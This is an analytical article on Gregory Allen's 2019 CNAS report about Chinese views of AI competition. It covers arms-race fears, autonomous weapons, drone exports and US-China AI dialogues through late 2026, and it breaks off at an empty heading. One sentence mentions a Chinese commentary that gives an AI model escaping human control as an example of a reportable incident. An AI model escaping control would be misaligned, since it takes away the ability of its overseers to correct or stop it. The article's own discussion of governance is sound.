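# Gregory Allen's "Understanding China's AI Strategy" (2019): Chinese Views of AI Competition and How the Report Has Held Up

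## How the report was made, what it claimed and how it was received

*Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) is a report by the American analyst Gregory C. Allen on how Chinese officials, military scholars and company executives think about artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 6 February 2019. Allen wrote the report because he thought American commentary on China's AI efforts was far from accurate. He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and set out what he learned in sixteen numbered judgments. They cover Chinese fears of an arms race, Chinese plans for military AI, and the strengths and weaknesses of China's AI industry compared with America's. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views are Allen's alone.

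### The author and the moment

Allen worked for the consulting firm Avascent and then ran market and competitive strategy at the space company Blue Origin before he joined CNAS as an adjunct fellow, according to GovExec's undated biography, *Gregory C. Allen*. After CNAS he went to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he became director of strategy and policy and dealt with foreign governments and militaries, including China's, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Gregory C. Allen* (2023). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, announced in April 2022 that it had hired him. He left CSIS in 2026 and now heads Decision Tree Research, a firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies, according to *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker page for the chip-industry trade fair SEMICON Taiwan.

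The trips took place in a tense period, after China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), the national AI strategy, in July 2017. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) describes the plan's three steps. By 2020 China was to draw level with the leading countries and have an AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan, about $22 billion at the time. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in parts of the technology, and by 2030 to be the leading AI power, with an industry worth more than 1,000 billion yuan. Allen treats the AIDP and Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan to cut the country's dependence on foreign technology, as the core of China's AI strategy.

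Events in 2018 gave the second plan new urgency. US export restrictions nearly bankrupted ZTE, a profitable Chinese telecoms firm, by cutting it off from American chips and other parts. That November, Tan Tieniu, a senior figure in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told legislators that China must avoid "repeating this disaster". China was also in a trade dispute with the US, which the CNAS report lists among the causes of China's worsening economy that year. In October, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, a top body of the Communist Party. Chinese officials who were asked about technology in those months were bound to bring up chips, but the worry predated the ZTE affair, as the date of Made in China 2025 shows.

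### Four trips and what they can show

Tsinghua University and the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs invited Allen to the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and a senior member of China's legislature, gave a keynote speech there, and Allen joined a private roundtable on AI. In October he attended the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference also held in Beijing. One of its hosts was the Academy of Military Science, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party rather than to the government ministries. The speakers included a major general from the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and an executive of a large arms manufacturer. In November Allen went to a JP Morgan investor conference in Hong Kong, where SenseTime, a Chinese maker of facial-recognition software, was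 pitching to potential investors. His last trip, in December, was a study tour of Shenzhen run by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and the Swedish foreign ministry.

Around these events Allen met dozens of people, and he withheld the names of those who expected anonymity. He also read Chinese documents, many in translations by Jeffrey Ding, Elsa Kania and others he thanks in the CNAS report. Kania, Lora Saalman, Helen Toner and other specialists gave him feedback.

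Evidence of this kind is useful for showing what well-placed Chinese were willing to tell a well-connected American in 2018. It also includes information that no policy document contains. Allen asked Chinese computer scientists about Parrots, SenseTime's in-house software for building AI systems, and found that nobody outside the company had heard of it, more than two years after its announcement. Public speeches can be revealing too, even when foreigners are present. At Xiangshan, General Wang Ning of the People's Armed Police boasted that big data and face recognition had helped to stop 1,200 "terror organizations" in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uighur minority. Outsiders cannot check the number, but the speech shows a commander publicly describing the use of AI for policing there.

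The same evidence is much weaker on what China's leaders believed in private. The organisers of the two Beijing forums chose the speakers and knew that foreigners would be listening. Allen opens his case that Chinese officials fear an arms race with Fu Ying's keynote, but says in a footnote that she "plays an important role in advancing Chinese interests before American think tank audiences". The arms executive had weapons to sell. The anonymous sources are also hard to assess, because "one official told me" leaves out the official's rank and ministry, and "many" out of dozens could mean five people or thirty. Since the PLA answers to the party, a diplomat's worry about AI weapons may also be poor evidence of what the people who order them think.

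Documents written for Chinese readers deserve more weight. Xi's remarks to the Politburo and Tan's speech to legislators were not aimed at Americans, although both became public. Allen's case is solid on dependence on foreign chips, where the private conversations and domestic documents agree. His evidence of arms-race fears includes only one domestic document that explicitly mentions the danger, a September 2018 white paper from a government think tank, and otherwise consists mostly of remarks to international audiences.

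Conversations at conferences can miss views that appear in Chinese military writing. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a 2024 manuscript, examines 140 Chinese-language articles from 1988 to 2022 with the words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers worked at Chinese military institutes, universities and companies. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and the prevailing mood is anxious, with writers warning that China's military lags in AI and must catch up. This is less confident than the "race of two giants" described in Tsinghua University's survey of Chinese AI, which Allen cites. Both can be right, because the survey covers civilian research and markets while the articles concern weapons, training and command. The articles are openly published and do not state the PLA's official position.

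### The sixteen judgments

Allen begins with a warning about his own exercise. China's leadership is a large group with varied views, he writes, and "any effort to generalize is inherently presumptuous and essentially guaranteed to oversimplify". He then goes ahead. In condensed form, the judgments in the CNAS report are these:

Why AI matters to Beijing

1. China's leaders, Xi included, believe that being at the forefront of AI is critical to future military and economic power.
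2. They want world leadership in AI and less dependence on imported technology.

International security

3. Chinese officials have begun to voice concern about arms race dynamics, in which each side builds weapons faster because it fears that the other will, and about the need for new norms and perhaps arms control.
4. Most of the leadership still sees more military AI as inevitable and pursues it aggressively. China already exports armed autonomous platforms and surveillance AI.
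5. The defence ministry has set up two large research organisations for AI and unmanned systems under the National University of Defense Technology.
6. The government sees AI as a chance for "leapfrog development", that is, for overtaking the United States by skipping a stage of military technology.

Strengths, weaknesses and foreign dependence

7. Officials and companies think that China has nearly caught up with the United States in AI research and commercial products.
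8. Access to foreign markets, technology and research partners made this position possible.
9. The leadership perceives major weaknesses in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors.
10. It wants to keep access to foreign technology for now and become independent in the long run.
11. The effort to reduce dependence is bearing fruit in smartphone supply chains and advanced chip design.

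Chips, money and power

12. Military uses aside, competition between nations over AI is likely to centre on semiconductors, because the most advanced AI increasingly depends on custom chips.
13. China's prospects in AI chips are strong, and probably stronger than in semiconductors as a whole.
14. Where China is behind in AI and chips, the gap will probably narrow.
15. A weak economy or a financial bubble could slow the AI sector.
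16. Commercial success in AI and chips adds to China's geopolitical power and to its military and espionage capabilities.

Half of these judgments (1 to 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10) concern what Chinese leaders and officials think or say. Later events cannot directly refute them, because the officials may sincerely have believed something false. The other half are Allen's own claims about Chinese institutions, industry and prospects, which the facts can prove wrong. He sometimes combines the two kinds of claim in one passage. Under judgment 7, for example, he reports the Chinese view that China has reached the first rank in AI, then adds that this view is correct, though with "important caveats".

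The report makes two recommendations, neither in detail. Allen wanted the United States to build up expertise on Chinese AI, and above all to translate and analyse Chinese publications as diligently as Chinese government bodies do American ones. One example of their diligence involved his own work. The 2018 white paper that warns against arms races, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, summarises a study on AI and national security that he and Taniel Chan had published at Harvard the year before.

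Allen also wanted Washington to put its own competitiveness first. He argues that American leaders have stronger tools for improving the position of the United States than for influencing China's, and that they "should prioritize accordingly". He says this would take funding, focus and a readiness for large changes, but he names no programme, agency or sum. The ZTE affair complicates his argument because, by his own account, American restrictions were powerful enough to bring a major Chinese company to the edge of bankruptcy. Part of an answer appears under judgment 14, where he observes that the restrictions on ZTE, like earlier US limits on chips for Chinese supercomputers, strengthened the Chinese leadership's conviction that the country had to become self-reliant.

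### Reception

The first press coverage focused on judgment 3. *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* (Vincent, 2019) appeared in The Verge on the day the report was published. Its headline attributes to China as a whole a concern that Allen attributes to particular officials and scholars, and its concrete scenario, an unintended escalation over a drone, came from one anonymous official. Vincent also reports the other side, including China's export of a drone whose maker advertises autonomous strikes, but the headline omits the aggressive pursuit of military AI that Allen describes under judgment 4.

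Nine days later, Zen Soo interviewed Allen for *Inside China Tech* (2019), a South China Morning Post podcast, in an episode about China's "race with the US for AI dominance" and how the trade war and the bans on Huawei and ZTE affected it.

On 30 April Allen briefed a defence audience in a speaker series run by the Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a research programme with ties to the Pentagon. The summary of the talk, NSI's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), covers the leapfrog idea, China's shortage of talent, its reliance on Western chips, and Allen's warning that China was unlikely to stagnate as the Soviet Union had. It also lists two ways China militarises AI, through its surveillance apparatus and through military-civil fusion, a policy under which companies and the armed forces share technology. It does not mention arms-race fears or arms control, which were the subject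 of The Verge's headline.

Two later academic papers cite the report without reviewing it. A footnote in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* lists Allen among those who believe that China might win the AI race. That description fits loosely at best, because he predicted no overall winner and devoted a long section to China's weaknesses. In the CNAS report, he expected China to secure "a defensible competitive advantage across many AI application markets" within five years, which is a stronger claim than catching up, and at least to narrow the gap in many segments of the chip market. His forecast assumed no major change in US policy to increase competitiveness and no major economic crisis in China.

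Zeng's objection is more serious, but it is aimed at a whole body of writing, with Allen cited as one of several examples. Zeng argues, from Chinese sources and fieldwork, that foreign analysts have mistaken a loose slogan for a master plan. Fourteen provinces announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the AIDP existed, so the central government was largely adopting local schemes. The provinces then competed for talent, companies and subsidies. Eleven of them set 2020 targets for their core AI industries that add up to 344 billion yuan, more than double the national goal. Four central agencies also fought over who should run AI policy.

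Allen already knew some of this. He writes that regional governments are mainly responsible for carrying out the strategy, and he quotes the AIDP's instruction to "follow the rules of the market". Yet most of his judgments about Chinese views treat "China's leadership" or "China's government" as a single actor with a single opinion. Zeng criticises this habit, and Allen concedes it in his opening caveat.

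Zeng's figures also cast doubt on Allen's claim that government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars." Allen pointed to two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan, but if provinces inflate their targets to impress Beijing and attract companies, their spending pledges may also be inflated. Zeng's data do support Allen on the danger of an investment bubble. Financing for China's AI industry fell from about 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019, and 336 Chinese technology start-ups closed that year.

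## Arms racing and accidental war: what Chinese officials said and what China then did

Judgment 3, the source of The Verge's headline, is that Chinese officials had recently begun to express concern publicly about an AI arms race. The most prominent of them, Fu Ying, said in her keynote at the World Peace Forum on 15 July 2018 that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI posed a threat to mankind, and that countries should cooperate to "preemptively prevent" it. She also said that China wanted a leading role in creating the norms.

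Allen heard more specific worries in private. One official told him that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because a state risks fewer of its own people when it attacks with machines. Others feared that, without clear norms for using such systems, one side could mistake the other's actions for an attack, leading to unintentional escalation. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank favoured "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. But he thought they would be uniquely difficult, since AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

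His objection is serious. Inspectors can count missiles and visit the plants that make nuclear material, but they cannot easily tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a human order or picks its own targets. The owner can also change that software after the inspectors leave. The claim that AI is cheap is weaker. Allen estimates elsewhere in the CNAS report that SenseTime alone had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. Large computing centres are also easier to find than software, but counting them would do little to control small armed drones.

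There is less written evidence. In its September 2018 white paper, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) urged the Chinese government to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries". The AIDP has no passage on arms races and only promises more international cooperation on AI laws and rules. Allen also cites Jack Ma, chairman of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, who told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 that competition over AI could lead to war.

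The CAICT white paper that Allen cites as a sign of Chinese concern is awkward evidence because it summarises his own study with Taniel Chan. Chinese government reports on AI also often cite American think tanks. So when Chinese officials use the vocabulary of American strategists, that cannot show that they reached the same worries on their own.

It does not show that they were just repeating talking points either. People can believe an argument they found in a foreign report, and CAICT addressed its advice to its own government. But the main worry in the 140 Chinese articles on military AI mentioned earlier is that China lags behind, a fear that makes a country race harder.

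### How a lost drone could start a war

The most concrete version of the escalation fear, which The Verge took from one anonymous official, involves drones. A commander who wants to look at a rival's ships in disputed waters needs less reason to send a drone than a piloted aircraft, because no pilot could be killed or captured.

The rival's commander is also more willing to fire at a drone than at a crewed aircraft, because shooting down a crewed aircraft kills people and may start a war. The commander therefore fires sooner, perhaps intending only a firm warning.

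The first government must now decide whether to treat the loss as damage to equipment or as an attack on its armed forces that calls for an armed reply. The two countries have not agreed on an answer. If one side fires on a drone as a mild signal and the other side takes it as an attack, the reply will look like unprovoked escalation to the side that fired, and the next exchange may involve people. This can happen even if neither commander is reckless. Autonomy adds to the risk because a government that sees a drone turn towards its ships cannot tell whether an officer ordered the move or the software made a mistake.

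The lack of a crew can also make it easier for both sides to back down. In June 2019, four months after the CNAS report appeared, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike back but called off the attack, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Iran was willing to fire, as in the official's scenario, but Trump did not escalate, although by his own account he stopped the strike only ten minutes before it was due.

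Specialists discuss such dangers in terms of strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first and little chance of going to war by mistake. Allen does not use the phrase in the main text of the CNAS report, but judgment 3 is largely about the risk of a mistaken war. The drone scenario gives neither side a reason to launch a surprise attack, but Allen later described one that does. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 CSIS commentary, he imagines a Chinese AI early-warning system that wrongly reports an American surprise attack, leading China to strike first in the belief that it is striking back.

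### A ban that would bind almost nothing

Under judgment 4, Allen points out that China was developing and exporting increasingly autonomous weapons while its officials lamented arms races. He does not treat this as proof of bad faith, because states have often lamented arms races they were taking part in. A government may sincerely prefer that nobody have a certain weapon and still want it if its rivals are going to have it. Arms programmes alone therefore cannot show whether officials mean what they say.

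Proposals for limits are more revealing, and Allen found his strongest evidence of insincerity in one of them. In April 2018 China submitted a position paper to a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, that is, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. China supported a ban, but its paper gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
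- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Few generals would order a weapon with all five characteristics, because commanders want to be able to call off an attack and avoid harming their own troops. If the ban covers only weapons with all five, a drone that finds and bombs radar stations by itself but returns to base on command would remain legal. Allen calls the definition "bizarrely narrow" and says such a ban would appear to be "both unnecessary and useless". In his view, the position brought China favourable press coverage and spared it a charge of hypocrisy over its own weapons.

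To justify its position, China argued that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for war and make wars more frequent, much as the official in Beijing told Allen. It also asked other states not to prejudge the discussion in ways that might hold back AI technology. A narrow definition serves both aims, since it lets China condemn the most frightening machines without giving up research on useful ones.

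In the CSIS commentary, Allen adds that China's UN papers of 2016 and 2018 supported a ban on using these weapons but not on developing them. He asks why Chinese companies, some owned by the military, were then exporting weapons they openly advertised as autonomous and lethal. A ban on use alone has a respectable precedent in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them. China's definition of these weapons is harder to defend, because it would exempt nearly every practical weapon from even the ban on use.

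Allen also writes that Chinese researchers seemed less concerned than Western ones, though he cautions that the evidence is limited. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter for a ban on autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. This is weak support, because scientists in mainland China have good reasons not to sign a foreign petition about weapons, whatever their views on the subject.

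The UN paper is good evidence of China's attitude to a ban, but it is little evidence of whether Chinese leaders feared accidents. A government can want to keep its autonomous weapons and still fear that a misread drone could start a war. Hotlines, rules for encounters and talks between officers can reduce that danger without requiring anyone to give up a weapon. If Chinese leaders were worried about escalation, their military had good reason to discuss it with the Americans.

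### The PLA's two refusals

The US Defense Department asked for such a discussion twice while Allen worked at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Allen disclosed in 2022 that the Chinese military had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. The exchange was unclassified, but the American government had not made it public. In 2023 he disclosed that he had given the American presentation at the 2021 talks. He therefore knows firsthand what the American side wanted to discuss, but he is also a party to the dispute.

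Prominent Chinese figures were publicly calling for this conversation at the time. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules on AI, and Fu Ying published similar appeals. In November 2021 the Global Times, a party newspaper, ran an English headline praising China for urging the UN to regulate military AI. Allen complains that people who did not know about the refusals, including the Oxford AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, praised the appeals.

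Allen attributes the gap partly to the PLA answering to the party, not the government. The Foreign Ministry is part of the government, so its diplomats at the UN have no authority over the armed forces and cannot easily make promises for them. Xi could give the PLA an order because he leads both party and state. Allen concludes that the US and Chinese militaries have to talk to each other directly.

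The refusals are another reason to doubt that diplomats' worries reflect the PLA's views. The PLA scholars whom Allen met in 2018 were closer to the armed forces than the diplomats were, but they worked at think tanks and held no command.

Allen reports no Chinese explanation for the refusals. He suggests that China had little to gain from talks, because the United States was already publishing a lot about how it tests and governs military AI, and China was getting credit for proposing dialogue without giving anything up. Secrecy may be another reason, since officers who believe their side is behind, as many of the Chinese military writers did, may not want to discuss with the stronger side how their systems fail. Both explanations are consistent with a real fear of accidents, if the PLA feared exposure more.

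### From nuclear weapons to a channel for AI incidents

The next agreement came in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans and not AI would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says this followed a year of grinding diplomacy. Unlike the Foreign Ministry, Xi can bind the PLA, because he also chairs the Central Military Commission.

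The commitment is still narrow. It does not cover conventional weapons, so it would not apply to the drone scenario. It also would not prevent Allen's false alarm, because a human leader would still make the final decision based on a warning from a faulty AI system. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, who wrote the 2026 CNAS piece, wanted experts from both sides to work out what human control means in practice.

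They also wanted talks on conventional forces, and asked what should happen if an autonomous ship from one country collides with one from the other, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. Critics argue that such talks encourage accommodation and would constrain the United States more than China, which has a poor record of keeping agreements such as the 2015 deal on cybersecurity. Stokes and Remler reply that the United States already has principles for military AI, which 54 other countries support, so it can press for responsible conduct without giving up capabilities. They consider military AI the most tractable AI issue between the two countries because both want to avoid an accidental war.

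US and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. China raised AI in general terms when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing had followed by May 2026. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI together with trade, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

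Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, although the Chinese statement gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

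The plans for the AI dialogue included little about weapons. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, listed three likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common scale for grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a place for more countries in AI governance. Its example of an incident was a model that escapes human control. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two sides would share testing methods and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

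Allen's point about who can speak for the PLA applies here too. Economic officials led the September talks, and they have no more authority over the armed forces than diplomats do. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

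Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account carried in Yicai's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Neither account mentions military AI or a session of the AI dialogue, so as of early December 2026 it is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place and, if so, who attended. Yicai names four Chinese officials at the leaders' meeting, none of them a military officer, though its list ends with "and others". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, but the Chinese accounts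 do not mention one.

Xi also spoke in Shenzhen of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for it. "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear strategy, but Xi was describing the whole relationship, including trade, drugs and online fraud, so his use of the term is not evidence of progress on the risks that Chinese officials described to Allen in 2018.

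### Concern, reputation and influence

One reading of this record is that the concern is real and has slowly produced results. Chinese officials raised the danger of accidents in 2018, Xi accepted a limit on AI in nuclear decisions in 2024, and in 2026 China agreed to report AI incidents to its main rival. A working channel would have a drawback for China, which would have to admit failures in its own models. Washington is also not always the more willing side. According to ChinaTechNews.com's longer version of the report on Bessent's speech, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

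The other reading is that China talks about AI risk to improve its reputation and gain influence. That would explain a UN proposal that required China to give up almost nothing, and public appeals for a dialogue that the PLA was refusing in private. China also presents itself as the defender of countries that American-led groups leave out. When a reporter asked in November 2026 about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Fu Ying's offer to lead on norms fits both readings equally well.

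A government can both fear an accident and want credit for saying so, but the evidence that China's concern is real is stronger on some issues than on others. China has accepted commitments on models that escape control that could prove inconvenient, which is some evidence of real concern. It has so far offered declarations and a ban with little content on conventional military AI, the subject of the drone scenario. For that risk, the planned memorandum on military crisis communications may matter more than the AI dialogue, because the PLA would have to take part. If the memorandum covers encounters with unmanned aircraft and ships, it will address the concern the official raised with Allen in 2018.

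## Military AI: the 2025 forecast, the exported drone and the leapfrog theory

The PLA was working to acquire military AI despite Chinese officials' fears about it. On 24 October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong, from the general office of the Central Military Commission, told the Xiangshan Forum that China aimed to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers". He expected information technology and "intelligent technology" to help. Chinese officers expect AI to transform war, as machines did first and computers and networks did later, and they call this coming stage intelligentized warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper described it as "on the horizon".

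Ding spoke of catching up. The next day, at the same forum, an arms executive promised much more.

### The forecast for 2025

Zeng Yi (not the Zeng who studied China's provincial AI plans) was a senior executive at NORINCO, China's third-largest arms maker by revenue. According to the CNAS report, he said that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting" and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. He also expected AI to take on a role in military command. He compared weapons to the body's hand, said AI would be its brain, and suggested that an "AI cluster" might come to dominate a command structure that humans dominate today. Allen thought this fitted wider Chinese military thinking. He cited a 2016 article from the Central Military Commission's joint operations centre, which argued that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol at Go showed AI's potential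 in combat command.

In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his 2023 testimony to a congressional commission, Allen said he had obtained the quotations by writing down what the simultaneous interpreters said. The passage in the 2019 report does not mention interpreters. The transcript released after the event left out Zeng Yi's talk and any sign that he had taken part, which Allen thinks was probably the work of government censors.

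The much-quoted line about empty battlefields therefore comes from one listener's record of an interpreter's English, and outsiders have no official text to check it against. Live interpreters often drop qualifications. The deletion suggests that somebody found the talk unwelcome, but the reason is unclear. The talk may have revealed real plans, or the speaker, an arms salesman, may have embarrassed his hosts by claiming to speak for China.

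Whether the forecast came true depends on how much the weapon does without a person. Under remote control, a person flies the drone and fires its weapons. With autonomous guidance, a person picks the target and software steers the weapon to it. Only a weapon whose software also chooses the target counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's submission to a British parliamentary committee, explains that American policy classes homing munitions as semi-autonomous when they attack types of target that people have specified beforehand.

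By 2025 remotely controlled drones were in wide use in the war in Ukraine, and autonomous guidance was spreading. Pilots marked a target and let software fly the drone the last stretch, because jamming often cut the radio link. But large numbers of soldiers were still dying in combat, so the prediction that no people would be fighting was wrong.

The prediction about autonomous weapons is harder to score. Long before Zeng Yi spoke, some weapons could already choose targets within a narrow class. Israel's Harpy, for example, which China bought in the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives on their source. If such weapons count, he predicted something that already existed. If he meant machines that routinely pick out soldiers and vehicles on their own, public evidence does not show that they were common by 2025.

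There is even less evidence on China. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, began with the PLA's 2011 dictionary definition of an AI weapon as one that uses AI to "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". She found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded one, but she found weapons that came close in some respects, including cruise and ballistic missiles with automatic target recognition, and old tanks reportedly converted to run by remote control or with some autonomy.

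NORINCO has since supplied a more advanced example. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a PLA exercise with the company's Intelligent Precision Strike System. The system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield and track targets, drew up strike plans and passed firing information to the weapons. This is closer to Zeng Yi's "brain" than to his battlefield without people. An officer can still approve each strike in such a system, so the exercise does not prove that the PLA lets software choose whom to attack. The September 2025 military parade in Beijing is even weaker evidence. The PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and large undersea drones, but as Kania points out, nobody can judge a machine's autonomy from its appearance.

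Allen and Kania disagree about how far China intends to reduce human control in warfare. Allen testified that the best available indications suggest an ambitious strategy that moves beyond human supervision on the battlefield, and his first example was Zeng Yi's speech. Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other militaries to remove humans from decisions. She also argues that Chinese leaders, who insist on the party's "absolute command" of the armed forces, may be reluctant to hand control to individual officers, let alone to machines.

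Kania's argument is the stronger one on the "AI cluster", since Zeng Yi sold weapons and did not decide how the PLA would command its troops. It is weaker on individual weapons, because a missile that picks its own target within an area chosen by a general does not threaten the party's control, and because Kania expects PLA capabilities to go well beyond what open sources reveal.

### One drone, many headlines

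Allen's main example of an autonomous weapon already on sale was the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan. He relied on Ziyan's website, which advertised that the drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions" and listed these as "fixed-point timing detection", "fixed-range reconnaissance" and "targeted precision strikes".

That clumsy English could describe either a drone that finds its own targets or one that flies to coordinates an operator has entered, takes pictures on a schedule and drops a bomb at a preset location. The second drone would guide itself but would not choose its targets.

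In the CNAS report, Allen presented Ziyan as an example of Chinese companies selling armed drones "with significant amounts of combat autonomy". He was more careful the day the report came out, when he told Vincent that the drone "is advertised" as capable of "full autonomy all the way up to targeted strikes". His 2023 testimony repeats the report's passage almost word for word, but says the drones "advertise" their autonomy. He evidently knew from the start that his evidence was an advertisement, but the report didn't say so. Even his statement to Vincent goes further than the sentence he quotes from the website, which does not contain the words "full autonomy".

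The claim reached the top of the Pentagon that autumn. Defense Secretary Mark Esper spoke on 5 November 2019 to a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress had set up. The official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, follows the CNAS report closely in several places:

| Subject | CNAS report, February 2019 | Esper, November 2019 |
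|---|---|---|
| Submarines | "low-cost, long-range, autonomous, and unmanned submarines" | "low cost, long-range, autonomous and unmanned submarines" |
| Drone exports | "many of its most advanced military aerial drones" | "some of the most advanced military aerial drones" |
| Stealth drones | "next generation stealth drones when those are available" | "next generation stealth UAVs when those come online" |
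| Autonomous strikes | "armed drones with significant amounts of combat autonomy" | "drones advertised as capable of full autonomy" |

Allen was by then chief of strategy and communications at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Defense One's *SecDef*. The press coverage does not name the speech's drafter, and Allen's job does not show whether he drafted it. But the shared wording means that Esper may not be an independent source on what Chinese drones could do.

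Esper used the word "advertised", and the reporter for Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* heard him stress it, apparently out of some scepticism. Other outlets were less careful. FlightGlobal began by stating as fact that China was exporting drones capable of autonomous attacks, although it added that nobody could tell which drone Esper meant. Defense One suggested Ziyan's newer Blowfish A3 and cited Allen's report on the company's sales. Futurism, citing Defense One, said the era of killer robots had arrived and called the drones "killbots". Within nine months, a claim from sales copy was being reported as the start of a new age in warfare, though nobody had published a test of the drone.

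The coverage also repeated a mistake. Allen writes that Ziyan was reportedly negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan "in November 2019", nine months after his report came out. The error is already in the February 2019 PDF of the CNAS report, so it did not come from a later web edit. Allen's footnote cites AFP's *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*, published on 9 November 2018. Another footnote dates an essay by Kania to October 2019, which is also impossible, and Allen repeated the wrong year for the sales talks in his testimony. The mistake matters little to his argument, but Defense One presented year-old news as current when it reported in November 2019 that Ziyan "is negotiating" with the two countries.

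Almost everything else known about the drone also comes from the company. At a 2018 air show in Zhuhai, a Ziyan saleswoman told AFP that buyers could have it fitted with an AK-47 or a machine gun. AFP reported that Abu Dhabi was already a customer. In April 2019, Ziyan sent Global Times a video of a drone dropping four bombs and claimed that its combat-ready helicopters were operating in four unnamed countries. The Blowfish A2 had also made a seven-minute demonstration flight at an exhibition. Genty-Boudry (2019), in *MAKS 2019*, quotes a company spokesperson at a Moscow air show as saying the armed A3 should be starting its deployment with Emirati forces.

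The flight and the video show that the drone can fly and drop bombs, but not whether a person or the drone chose the target. Kania concluded in 2020 that nobody could confirm the drone's capabilities beyond Ziyan's marketing.

The advertisement could still be true in a crude sense. Breaking Defense points out that a weapon that fires at anything warm and roughly human-sized is much easier to program than one that can tell a soldier from a civilian. The simpler weapon also needs no secure radio link to a human supervisor. A small company could probably build such a drone, and it would be dangerous, but it would not be evidence of advanced Chinese AI.

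### Two research centres and their parent

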